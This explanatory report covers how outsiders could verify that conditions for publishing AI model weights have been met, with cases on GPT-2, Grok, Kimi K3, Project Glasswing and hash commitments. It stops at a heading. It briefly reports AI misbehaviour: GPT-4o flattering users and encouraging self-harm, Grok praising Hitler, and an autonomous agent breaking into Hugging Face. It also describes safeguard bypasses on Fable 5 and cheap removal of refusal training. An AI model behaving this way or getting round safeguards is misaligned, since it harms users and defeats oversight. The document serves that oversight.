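# Independent verification that conditions for opening model weights have been met

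## What has to be checked before weights are opened

Some companies that build large AI models let people use them only through a website or a paid connection to the company's computers. Others publish their models as files that anyone can download, run and alter. Some developers keep a model private at first and say they will publish it once a condition is met, such as the passing of a set period or the arrival of a newer model. The developer usually knows best whether its condition has been met, but it often has commercial reasons to prefer one answer. Independent verification therefore requires settling who else could confirm it and what the developer would have to show them.

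### Weights, and why publication is final

An AI model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns a question into an answer. Training sets them by running the model on a vast number of examples. A model has open weights when its developer lets anyone download these numbers. This is less than "open source" usually means. Most of these developers don't release the training data, so outsiders can run and change the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch.

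A 2024 report by NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, describes the consequences of publishing a model's weights. Users can retrain the model for purposes its developer never planned. They can run it on their own machines, which protects their data but also hides what they do, including from the developer. The developer cannot withdraw their access, and taking the files off Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, does not delete copies already downloaded.

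*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) uses two OpenAI releases to show that a developer can withdraw a closed model but not an open-weight one. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers then found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month. Legal demands can limit the use of very large open-weight models somewhat, because these tend to run in commercial data centres, but they cannot recall the weights.

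Publishing the weights also lets people remove the safeguards. Anyone who holds the weights can switch off a filter outside the model. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is only slightly harder to undo. Casper and colleagues report that the best resistance outside testers have confirmed is to several hundred steps of hostile retraining, and that even an attack of thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

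### Four kinds of release condition

A release condition is a stated event or finding after which a developer says it will, or may, publish a model's weights. If the developer says only that it "may" publish, confirming that the condition has been met removes an obstacle to publication but does not commit the developer to publishing.

The simplest condition is a delay, as when a company launches a model in January and says it will release the weights in July. Under a successor condition, the company promises to open version 3 once version 4 has replaced it. A parity condition holds when models that are already open are about as capable, so opening one more adds little risk. OpenAI used similar reasoning before it released gpt-oss in 2025, concluding that the model was not substantially more dangerous than what already existed. A clean-record condition holds when a model has been in restricted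 use for a time without serious misuse or failure. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 is an early example.

A verifier can confirm that a delay or successor condition has been met without learning whether the model is dangerous, because these conditions concern dates and products. Parity and a clean record are claims about risk and are much harder to check.

Parity depends on the idea of marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. NTIA counts a risk as marginal only if it exceeds the risk from each of three sources: similar models whose weights stay closed, other technology such as search engines and smaller models, and weights already in circulation. It adds that one unsafe open model does not make it wise to distribute another. The baseline can also rise with each release. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight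 AI Risk Management Framework*, warn that small increases can compound even when each looks acceptable alone. If ten developers in turn each exceed the most dangerous open model by 5%, each can plausibly claim parity, but the last model is 63% more dangerous than the one they started from.

### What a verifier has to establish

A verifier is whoever checks the claim that a release condition holds. The work comes down to three questions.

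**Did the stated event happen?** If the condition is a fixed delay, checking the date is enough. If the condition is that a successor has replaced the model, someone has to settle whether "replaced" means that the old model has left service or only that a newer one is on sale. Checking for a clean record requires usage logs, incident reports and an estimate of how much misuse the developer's monitoring would have caught. "No serious incidents in six months" is weak evidence from a company that inspects one conversation in ten thousand. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues more generally that the absence of catastrophic misuse so far is not evidence of safety.

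Some conditions refer to events that only the developer can see. Z.AI, a Chinese developer, staged the release of its model GLM-5.3 in 2026, citing the risk of misuse. Vetted security partners first tried the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then broadened access, and it published the weights only after its safety evaluations and release preparations were complete. This account comes from Tse and colleagues, who wrote their framework with Z.AI, and it omits the partners' names and findings. An outsider can confirm the order of events but not what Z.AI required for the evaluations and preparations to count as complete.

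**Does the evidence concern the model that the developer will publish?** Developers constantly revise their models, often without changing the name. Tse and colleagues recommend retesting the affected parts after any material change in training data, later training, architecture, tools or mode of release. Moving from hosted access to download is therefore a material change, even if the weights stay the same. It is easier to check that the file is the same. A tester who has had the weights can compute a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file does, and anyone can compare it with the hash of the published file.

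**Does the evidence still hold once users can remove the safeguards?** A record from restricted use covers a model whose filters were on, whose accounts were monitored and whose weights were out of reach, so it doesn't show what people could do by modifying the model after publication. Testers can examine this through adversarial fine-tuning, in which they retrain the model to remove its refusals or improve its dangerous skills and then measure what it can do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists such worst-case testing among its priorities for open models. However, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such tests before release. They add that no existing test suite covers the full range of ways to tamper with a model, which include merging it with another and deleting some of its weights.

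### Testing, auditing and certifying

People often use "test", "audit" and "certify" interchangeably, but they mean different things. A test measures a property, such as how often a model completes a hacking exercise. An audit is wider. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets a standard. To certify is to put one's name to the conclusion that a condition holds for a particular version under stated assumptions. Even a very good test may give no basis for certification, because nobody agreed beforehand what score would count as parity.

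Brundage and colleagues want certificates to lapse when a material change undermines them. That rule is sensible for a hosted model, since the company can restrict the model while auditors reassess it. But once weights are published, a lapsed certificate doesn't affect the copies in circulation, so the certificate has to be correct at the time of release. Brundage and colleagues intend their proposals mainly for closed models and note that only some apply to open-weight ones.

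An assurance level is a grade for how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves, given what the auditor could see. Brundage and colleagues define four. At the lowest, auditors spend a few weeks or months querying the model from outside and reading a limited set of documents. They take the company's statements largely at face value and cannot detect deliberate concealment. Brundage and colleagues guess that this costs $300,000 to $600,000. At the next level, which takes months and perhaps $1 million or more, auditors also repeat a sample of the company's own tests. The top two levels, which aim to catch deliberate deception, were not yet feasible in January 2026.

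### Who could do the checking

The developer has the logs, weights and training records, so on knowledge alone it is the best-placed verifier. Under self-certification, the developer alone decides and announces that its condition for opening the weights has been met, as with Meta's Muse Spark in 2026. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that without a shared standard, outsiders can only take the developer's word.

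A developer can instead bring in a third-party evaluator, an organisation outside both the company and government, such as METR or Apollo Research. Governments also have their own testing bodies, chiefly the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised non-profits and government institutes together employ only a few hundred people on this work.

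The public can also verify some conditions, such as whether a set date has passed. Once the weights are out, thousands of researchers can test the model more thoroughly than any hired team, but by then their findings can no longer affect the decision to release it.

Independence depends on who pays, who grants access and who may publish. At a minimum, the evaluator's fee should not vary with the verdict. Brundage and colleagues think this is not enough, because an evaluator may still expect that future work depends on pleasing the client. They suggest looking at payment by insurers or from an industry levy. Access creates the same pressure, because developers mostly take part voluntarily and may not show their next model to an evaluator who embarrasses them. Most evaluations run under privately negotiated, confidential contracts, and if the developer can veto publication, outsiders will tend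 to see approvals but not refusals. A government institute needs no fee from the developer, but it may still need the developer's consent for access, and its own government may want the model opened for strategic reasons.

### What a certificate is worth

Suppose a release condition has a 70% chance of holding before anyone checks it. Of 1,000 such claims, 700 would be true and 300 false. If a careful verifier passes 95% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones, it approves 665 true claims and 60 false ones. Of these 725 approvals, 665 are correct, so approval raises the chance that the condition holds from 70% to about 92%.

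A lenient verifier also passes 95% of the true claims, but it passes 80% of the false ones. Of its 905 approvals, 665 are correct, so the chance that an approved claim is true rises only to about 73%. Nearly all of a certificate's value lies in the verifier's readiness and ability to refuse a false claim. Dependence on the developer's documents, money or goodwill erodes both.

Two careful verifiers whose errors are unrelated would together bring the chance to about 98%, but if both rely on the same summary from the developer, the second adds very little.

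Whether 92% is enough depends on how much harm each kind of error would do. The developer can reverse a wrong refusal next month, after a delay to real benefits, but can never reverse a wrong approval. Opening is worthwhile, on average, when the chance that the condition holds, times the benefit of opening now, exceeds the chance that it does not, times the harm of a wrongful release. With no verifier, the 70% estimate justifies opening if that harm is less than 2.3 times the benefit. The lenient verifier's approval raises that limit to 2.8 times, and the careful one's to about 11. For a model that might help someone start an epidemic, the harm may be far more than 11 times the benefit.

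Refusing to open weights is not a safe default, because it withholds the benefits of open models. Open weights let hospitals and banks keep sensitive data on their own premises, and let speakers of neglected languages adapt a model in ways its maker never would. They also allow safety research that needs the model's internals. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) adds that a model on one's own hardware does not change without warning. It also notes that running Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, takes at least $200,000 of chips, so publishing a model's weights does not mean everyone can run it.

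Delay can also hurt security. In July 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of the company's systems. According to Fortune (2026), the company's security team first tried a leading closed American model, but its guardrails blocked the work, and the team then used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI. The incident is good evidence for having a capable open model at hand, but weaker evidence for opening any particular additional model, since GLM 5.2 was already available and was sufficient.

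*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) formally models the trade-off in withholding weights. Well-resourced attackers and ordinary defenders each obtain a substitute for the withheld model at a random time, on average after 1.05 years for attackers and 1.43 for defenders in the base case. After a year, about 61% of these attackers would have a substitute, compared with 50% of defenders, so withholding would be holding back more of the defenders. But publication also gives the weights to casual attackers who would have found no substitute, and the analysis adds a separate penalty because published weights cannot be recalled.

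Commey compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Immediate release with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, early access for selected defenders followed by publication in 31.3%, continued control in 18.3%, and release with minimal restrictions in the rest. These shares are not probabilities, because they depend on assumed inputs. Widening the ranges of those inputs raised the share for continued control to 32.3%. More usefully, the model implies that a waiting period gives defenders a head start only if they put their protections in place before attackers find a substitute and before the publication date. Confirming that six months have passed therefore does not show that defenders got a head start.

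## GPT-2 in 2019: judging a clean record

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could turn a few typed words into several coherent paragraphs. The company worried that people would use it for phishing emails and other deception, so it published a small version and held back the full one. It then published progressively larger versions and released the full weights in November, having seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

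### Four sizes in nine months

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, according to its own account, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). A version with 124 million parameters, or individual weights, came out in February, followed by one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with about 1.5 billion, in November. Each smaller model served as a trial for the next. People could download, retrain and run it without OpenAI's involvement, while the company watched for harm.

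In August OpenAI named four institutions that were studying both the 774-million-parameter version and the unreleased full model. Cornell University was studying how easily machine-written disinformation persuades people. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies was studying how extremists could use the model. The University of Oregon was building tests for bias. The University of Texas at Austin was examining whether software could still recognise GPT-2's writing after the model was retrained on specialised text.

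Cornell's first results made OpenAI more cautious. In one group of readers, 72% judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had selected some of the samples, as a propagandist would, so the figure reflects the combined work of the model and an editor. By November, Cornell had also scored three model sizes for credibility on a ten-point scale: 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the full model. The full model scored only 0.19 points higher than the middle one, which had scored 0.65 points higher than the smallest. OpenAI said this made it more inclined to release the full model.

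Middlebury's finding was less reassuring. Its researchers retrained GPT-2 on four ideologies (white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism) and showed that the resulting models could produce propaganda for them.

Detection also fell short of the accuracy OpenAI had said in August that a system in real use would probably need, which was 99.9% to 99.99%. Its own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output. The gap matters because people write most of the text a detector checks. Suppose a machine wrote 100 of 10,000 articles. A detector that is right 95% of the time about both kinds flags 95 of those, along with 495 that people wrote. At 99.9%, it flags nearly all 100 and only about ten by people. OpenAI accepted that its detector was not good enough to use alone, but released the model anyway, partly to help others work on detection.

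### Who called the record clean

OpenAI alone judged whether GPT-2's record was clean. Its partners studied what the model could do, but none was assigned to find out how people were using it. In August the company said that a partner's finding, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model, could change its release plan, but it set no threshold for either. When Middlebury showed that extremists could adapt the model, OpenAI kept to its plan. That is defensible, since Middlebury had demonstrated possible misuse and OpenAI was looking for actual misuse. But without a threshold, nobody outside the company could tell whether the condition for release had been met.

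Although other developers had released larger models since August, OpenAI also kept to its plan so that the field would have a complete staged release to learn from. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that if AI had no historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, someone had to create them. In the same article, Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, applauded the gradual process but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

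Outsiders could download each model, confirm its size, repeat the detection tests with OpenAI's published detector and run their own surveys of readers. But they had to rely on OpenAI's own account of what its search for misuse had found. The partners had early access to the full model under a contract that *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* summarises. They needed OpenAI's approval to publish, which OpenAI could withhold only on safety grounds.

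An experiment that autumn suggests how much the search could miss. For *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites*, Weiss used the smallest GPT-2 to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme and submitted them to a federal website between 26 and 30 October 2019, shortly before the final release. They made up 55.3% of the comments submitted. Survey respondents who tried to tell them from other comments did no better than chance. Weiss withdrew the comments afterwards, but someone with worse intentions could have left them there, and OpenAI would probably never have known.

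OpenAI conceded in November that it could not be aware of all threats, and added that motivated people could build their own copy. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. This is close to a parity argument, and it probably justified the release better than the clean record did. OpenAI (2024) later gave a simpler account in a comment to the US government, writing that it gained the confidence to release the full weights when it "did not observe significant misuse effects".

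### What a verifier would need to see

People ran GPT-2 on their own machines, so OpenAI had no logs of what they did. According to the forum post *Staged release*, the term once meant publishing a weaker version first, but now mostly means giving limited access to a closed model on the developer's servers. Trials of this newer kind produce logs that a verifier could examine.

A verifier can only read logs that have not been deleted. In June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said it would keep all traffic on its strongest models for 30 days and then delete it in almost all cases. Deletion protects customers' privacy, but a verifier who arrived at the end of a six-month trial could read only the last month of logs, so the verifier would have to sample them throughout the trial.

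The verifier also needs the number of uses and the number of separate users, because a month without reported problems is weak evidence if hardly anyone had access. The trial must also run for a substantial time. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports no known standard length and estimates that substantial research on social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. It also describes the case of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI at first offered only as a hosted service in 2022. The weights leaked after 12 days.

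Then someone has to define a serious incident, and a dispute in June 2026 shows how hard that is. Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Amazon researchers bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. After learning of this, the US government imposed export controls on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone until the end of the month. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) classes the episode as minor because several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration.

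The company and the government reacted very differently to the same report. Anthropic acknowledged that the industry had no agreed measure of severity and proposed scoring each bypass on four points: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. The developer would have to set any scale before the trial starts, because otherwise it could decide what counts as serious after seeing what happened.

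Finally, logs record only what happened on the developer's servers. Victims, security firms and independent researchers see other evidence, and their reports don't reliably reach the public. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave describes confidentiality agreements that suppress disclosure and developers with an incentive to play down what researchers find. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many of those developers. A verifier would need its own channel for reports, since the developer's files may contain only a softened version of them.

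### What zero incidents can prove

Suppose the verifier has all this and finds no serious incident in n uses. If each use independently has the same small chance p of causing one, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually rule out any p that would make a clean record less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives an upper limit of p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is very close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This approximation is called the rule of three. *Very Fast Streaming Submodular Function Maximization* (2020) applies it to sorting streams of data and gives the example of 1,000 uneventful trials, after which the rate is probably below 0.003. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) uses the exact formula and gives 2,995 as the number of clean cases needed to show a rate below one in 1,000.

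Monitoring misses some incidents, so the upper limit on p has to be higher. If monitoring catches only a share d of incidents, the verifier is measuring the rate of detected incidents, p × d, and the upper limit on p becomes 3/(n × d). With 10 million uses, no detected incidents, and monitoring that catches one in ten, the limit is three per million uses, so the clean record is compatible with about 30 serious incidents. If 30 had occurred, and each had a 10% chance of being noticed, the chance that all 30 escaped notice would be 0.9^30, or about 4%. If a company inspects one conversation in ten thousand and has no other way of noticing incidents, the same clean record is compatible with about 30,000.

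So d matters as much as n, and it is much harder to estimate. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* finds no agreed way to judge whether a developer's safeguards against biological misuse are effective. A verifier could estimate d by planting known examples of misuse in the traffic and counting how many the monitoring flags. The estimate will be too high if real misuse is subtler than the planted examples.

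The rule of three also assumes that n was fixed in advance. A developer that watches the record and declares success once it looks good enough breaks that assumption and needs a method designed for repeated looks. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers one that keeps a running upper limit on the chance that the next input produces a failure not seen before. Testers may stop once the limit falls below a threshold they chose beforehand. The method controls the probability of stopping too early, but its basic form still assumes that inputs arrive independently from one unchanging source.

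Attackers violate that assumption in several ways. One person can send thousands of requests. *Two Conformal Constructions* makes the same point about documents, where a shared author can invalidate the calculation. If 200 organisations use a model 10 million times and the verifier wants to estimate the share of malicious users, the sample size is closer to 200 than to 10 million. If all 200 behave well, the upper limit on that share is about 1.5%, and it applies only to organisations chosen the same way. Attackers also copy each other, so a long quiet period can end in a burst of attacks once somebody shares a method that works.

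They can also choose when to act. Suppose a developer has promised to publish the weights if six months pass without serious misuse. Someone who discovers a dangerous use in the second month has a good reason to keep quiet for the other four. The formula works for machine parts that fail at random, but not for people who have read the release condition and are waiting for it to be met.

### A record earned behind safeguards

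GPT-2's smaller versions were at least tried under the right conditions, because they were open and anyone could retrain them, as with the full model later. Trials on a developer's servers produce the logs that OpenAI lacked, but they test the model with its safeguards on.

Fable 5 shows how much this can matter. It is a closed model, but a developer who wanted to open a similar one would face the same problem. When Anthropic's filters flag a request to Fable 5 about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. Months of clean use in those fields would therefore mostly be evidence about Opus 4.8, not about Fable 5 without its filters. Anthropic also offers the same underlying model with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, under the name Claude Mythos 5, but only to partners it has vetted. Neither case shows what would happen if untrusted users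 had the model without safeguards, as they would if its weights were published.

The reply is that a developer still learns what misusers want by hosting a model. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that years of serving GPT-3 from its own machines had taught it about patterns of misuse. It also described working with Microsoft to detect and disrupt state-linked hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. Knowing what those hackers asked for helps testers decide what to try in adversarial fine-tuning, so the reply has some merit. But OpenAI used the example to argue nearly the opposite, that it could not have disrupted the hackers if the weights had been public.

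A bad record is a much stronger reason to withhold a model's weights than a good record is to publish them, because if people manage to do serious harm with the safeguards on, they will find it easier with the safeguards off. A verifier could learn more from a good record if the developer also disclosed the attempts that its filters blocked. Zero incidents alongside 5,000 blocked requests for help with an attack would mainly show that the filters worked. Zero incidents with almost no attempts might mean that demand was low, or that the people who would have tried never had access.

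### The Glasswing Standard

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing. It gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking skills, so they could find and fix flaws in important software before such models became common. The online forum post *Proposal: The Glasswing Standard* (2026) suggests turning this arrangement into a way of judging whether models are safe to release.

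The major developers and the government would agree on a standard group of organisations to receive each new model two or three months early. Each organisation would regularly publish its view on whether the model was safe yet, using its own definition of "safe". At first these views would only be advisory. Over time the public would learn whose judgements were reliable, and a later version of the scheme might require a supermajority of the group to approve a release, or delay the release until few new problems were being reported.

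This would improve on what Glasswing's partners have publicly contributed so far. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners and the company had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities by late May. That is strong evidence of the model's skill, but it doesn't show whether the partners thought the model was ready for the public. Anthropic made that judgement itself. On 2 June, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that the company had yet to develop safeguards strong enough for general release. On 9 June, the company released Fable 5 and called its safeguards robust enough. Dated statements from 50 organisations would have shown whether anyone outside Anthropic had also been persuaded that week.

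As a test for opening weights, the proposal has serious gaps. "Safe" could mean something different in each report. The organisations would presumably use a hosted model, so their approval would not cover a copy that anyone can retrain, unless some of them also received and attacked the weights. They might also fear losing access if they were too critical. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) had already proposed a remedy, a neutral "staged release board" that would choose who gets early access. Industry-wide membership would also help. *Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?* argues that as long as OpenAI stays outside, Glasswing looks like a club led by Anthropic.

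The promised track records would take years to become informative. If one release in twenty led to serious harm, an organisation that approved everything would be right 95% of the time, and at four releases a year it would make its first mistake after about five years on average. Warnings would be even harder to assess, because when a developer heeds one and holds a model back, nobody finds out whether it was correct.

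One commenter on the post objected that early access concentrates power, because established organisations and capable attackers pass vetting most easily. The proposal's author answered that a developer can watch a few dozen organisations far more closely than it can watch the public. The commenter conceded that the problem would be somewhat less serious if everyone eventually got the same model with no added restrictions. Opening the weights would meet that condition, although a head start of a few months would still be an advantage.

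The group could be more useful if it answered a narrower question. A bank or a power company knows whether it has fixed the flaws that the model found in its own systems, but it can't say with much authority whether the model is safe for the world. Whether those flaws have been fixed bears directly on whether a delay has given defenders time to prepare. Fixing them can be slow. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious vulnerabilities to the maintainers of open-source projects it had scanned, and they had patched 75.

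## Grok and Kimi K3: checking a date, a successor and which model was released

A promise to open a model by a certain date, or once a newer one has replaced it, should be easier to check than one that depends on a clean record. Elon Musk's company xAI has made several such promises about its Grok models since 2024. The Chinese company Moonshot AI made one about Kimi K3 in July 2026 and kept it on the promised day. xAI's record is mixed, and some of its promises were too vague to tell whether it had kept them.

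### What xAI promised

On 11 March 2024 Musk announced that xAI would open Grok within a week. The company published the weights of Grok 1 six days later.

The next promise was to open a model once its successor was ready. When xAI launched Grok 3 in February 2025, The Independent quoted Musk as saying that the company's general approach was to open the last version once the next was "fully out". xAI would open Grok 2 when Grok 3 was "mature and stable", probably within a few months. It opened Grok 2 in August, six months later. Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) reported that Musk had unveiled Grok 3's own successor in July. Either Grok 3 became mature and stable only after xAI had moved on to Grok 4, or the company was late. Outsiders can't tell which, because xAI never defined "mature and stable".

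In August 2025 Musk switched to an approximate date. Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk's xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5* quotes his post on X saying that xAI would open Grok 3 "in about 6 months", or around February 2026. That February, Musk answered "Yes" to a question on X about opening Grok 3. TechBriefly reported that this fulfilled the pledge, but Musk had only repeated it, this time without a date.

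By early December 2026, there was still no sign of Grok 3's weights. xAI had opened only Grok 1 and Grok 2. "About six months" could reasonably mean seven or eight months, but not fifteen.

The older successor rule would have required publication too. By the end of September 2026, xAI had released Grok 4.1, 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7. According to its notice *Grok Model Retirement on May 15, 2026*, it had also stopped offering both Grok 3 and the original Grok 4 through its API, the paid connection that lets other companies' software use a model, so Grok 3's successor was also obsolete. xAI may have a good reason for waiting, such as a safety or commercial concern, but its promises did not require it to give one.

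### Kimi K3 arrives on time

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and said that it would release the weights by 27 July. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* (2026), a page on Hugging Face, named the model, counted down to the date and said that the weights would appear on that page. hfviewer's *Kimi K3, previewed* (2026), on a community site, gave the announced hour as midnight UTC at the start of 27 July. The hour matters because a calendar date lasts 50 hours worldwide, from its start in the earliest time zone to its end in the latest.

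Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, noted on 27 July that Moonshot had released the weights that day as promised, in files totalling 1.56 terabytes. Anyone with a web browser could have confirmed the release without the company's help.

Moonshot's punctuality is weak evidence of how well dated promises work in general, because the company had to wait less than two weeks and had a commercial reason to publish. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after the launch because demand had outrun its computing capacity. Once the weights were out, other companies could run K3 on their own machines and spread it further than Moonshot could alone. xAI promised to open Grok 3 six months ahead. By the due date, its plans had changed and it had a new owner, SpaceX, which bought it in February 2026.

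The date also had no safety condition attached. Axios pointed out in *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) that developers couldn't independently inspect, modify or run the model until its release.

Moonshot's promise also didn't specify a licence. Its licence for an earlier model, Kimi K2, had a mild restriction that required very large businesses to display the name "Kimi K2" in their products. The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model* reports that xAI's stricter terms for Grok 2 forbid using it to develop or train other large AI models. A company could therefore keep a promise to open a model and still forbid some of the uses people wanted it for.

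Because dates are easy to check, outsiders can track whether developers release weights when they said they would. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) ranks leading models in a chart whose key lists open weights, closed, and "Weights promised, not shipped". Outsiders can compile such a list without access to the developer, but it cannot force anyone to publish.

### A promise that an outsider could rule on

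Grok 3 could count as replaced when Grok 4 launched on 9 July 2025. If "stable" means 90 days in service, the date is 7 October 2025. If Grok 3 had to leave xAI's API first, the date is 15 May 2026, and if it had to leave every xAI product, the date may be later. xAI could have defended any of these readings, which are more than ten months apart.

Had xAI wanted an outsider to be able to rule on its promise, it could have written something like this when it launched Grok 3:

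> xAI will publish the weights of Grok 3 on its Hugging Face page, under the Apache 2.0 licence, within 180 days of first selling access to a Grok model with a higher version number, and by 28 February 2027 at the latest. It will publish the version that was in service on the day before that newer model went on sale. If it decides not to publish, it will announce this before the deadline and give its reason.

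Under this wording, the launch of Grok 4 would have set a deadline of 5 January 2026, and a journalist could have determined on 6 January that xAI had missed it. The final date applies even if xAI renames its products or never sells a successor. Naming the licence stops the company from meeting the promise by releasing the weights under unusable terms.

The last sentence addresses the best argument for vagueness, which is that a developer may learn something alarming while it waits. A rigid deadline could then push it to publish a model it now believes is dangerous. An explicit exception lets the developer hold back but requires it to say so. Outsiders might be unable to judge the reason, but they would know the company had changed its mind and could ask someone with access to investigate.

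### Making the delay a legal duty

A company that breaks a voluntary promise suffers little more than embarrassment. In *Position*, Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025) propose a legal duty to publish models, but only small ones. Any laboratory that releases a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, would have to publish an "analog" of it within one to three months. The analog would have 0.5% to 5% as many parameters as the original. The laboratory would train it on the same data and then teach it to imitate the original, a process called distillation. The original could stay private, while researchers used the analog to develop safety methods that also work on the original.

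Companies would report when and how they made each analog, and national AI safety institutes could audit the reports. Regulators could fine a company that failed to comply, publish a notice naming it or temporarily suspend its future releases. The scheme would be voluntary in its first year and compulsory after that. In the EU, it would fit with the AI Act's transparency rules. In the United States, Upadhyay and colleagues want to tie enforcement to the Export Control Reform Act. That looks like a weak basis, because export controls restrict the transfer of technology, and forcing a company to publish something would probably need a new law.

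The public could check whether a file had appeared within three months and count its parameters, but little else. To confirm that it was between 0.5% and 5% of the original's size, they would need to know the original's size, which the proposal deliberately lets companies keep vague. They also couldn't confirm that the company had used the same training data. An auditor would need internal records to establish that the analog was really related to the deployed model and not a harmless substitute.

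The scheme is useful only if findings carry over from small models to large ones. Upadhyay and colleagues cite an experiment on models with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. Researchers learned a correction on a model with 0.5 billion parameters and transferred it to models with 1.5 and 3 billion, where the trigger's success rate fell from nearly 100% to below 5%. But in the transfer experiments they describe, the larger model was at most eight times the size of the smaller one. Under the proposal, it would be 20 to 200 times the size.

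The cost estimate is also for a smaller analog than Kimi K3 would need. Upadhyay and colleagues estimate that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost $92,759, about 0.1% of the cost of training a frontier model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so its smallest permitted analog would have 14 billion. Even at several times the estimated price, that analog would be cheap for a company that can train a model like Kimi K3.

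### A name does not identify a model

Weights released on time may still not be those of the model that people used and testers examined. In August 2025 Musk said that xAI had opened Grok 2.5, its best model of the previous year. On its download page, *Grok 2*, xAI calls the model Grok 2 and says only that it trained and used the model in 2024. Both names may well refer to the same model, but outsiders had no published fingerprint to check this against.

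A developer can also move a name from one model to another. Since 15 May 2026, software that requests "grok-3" from xAI's API has received answers from Grok 4.3. The old name still works, so a customer who missed the notice might not realise that the model has changed. If xAI published Grok 3 now, people could compare the file with the model that used to run on the API only if someone had saved its answers before the switch.

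They would also have to know which version of Grok 3 the answers came from. In July 2025 Musk said Grok had been "significantly improved". Days later the chatbot praised Hitler, and xAI reversed some of the changes. A company can make such changes by retraining the model or rewriting the hidden instructions it adds to every conversation, and users see the same name either way.

### Publishing a fingerprint before the tests

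A hash commitment fixes a model's identity before anyone tests it. The developer publishes a hash, the short fingerprint of a file, and cannot later substitute another file without people noticing. The procedure has five steps:

1. The developer freezes the model and gathers every file needed to run it, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer, which cuts text into the pieces that the model reads.
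2. It computes a hash of the whole set. With SHA-256, a standard method, the result is 64 characters long and reveals nothing useful about the weights.
3. It publishes the hash, with a date, somewhere it cannot quietly edit.
4. The testers write the hash into their report.
5. After the release, anyone can download the files, compute the hash and compare it with the one in the report.

A matching hash shows that the developer has published the files it committed to, because there is no publicly known way to make a different file with the same SHA-256 hash. But the testers may have examined different files. A tester who had the weights could compute the hash independently, while one who used the model over the internet could only copy the hash the developer supplied.

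A dishonest developer could also publish hashes for ten versions and later reveal whichever one suited it. Developers therefore have to state, when they publish a hash, which product and which tests it belongs to.

Honest developers can produce a hash mismatch by accident. Kimi K3's files work out at about 4.5 bits per parameter, so Moonshot published the weights in a heavily rounded form. A copy at 16 bits per parameter would fill about 5.6 terabytes and have a different hash, even if it gave almost the same answers. So the developer has to commit to the exact format it will publish. If it trains the model further before release, as with the later safety-tuned version of Meta's Muse Spark, the hashes will differ because the released version is a different model.

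### Comparing answers

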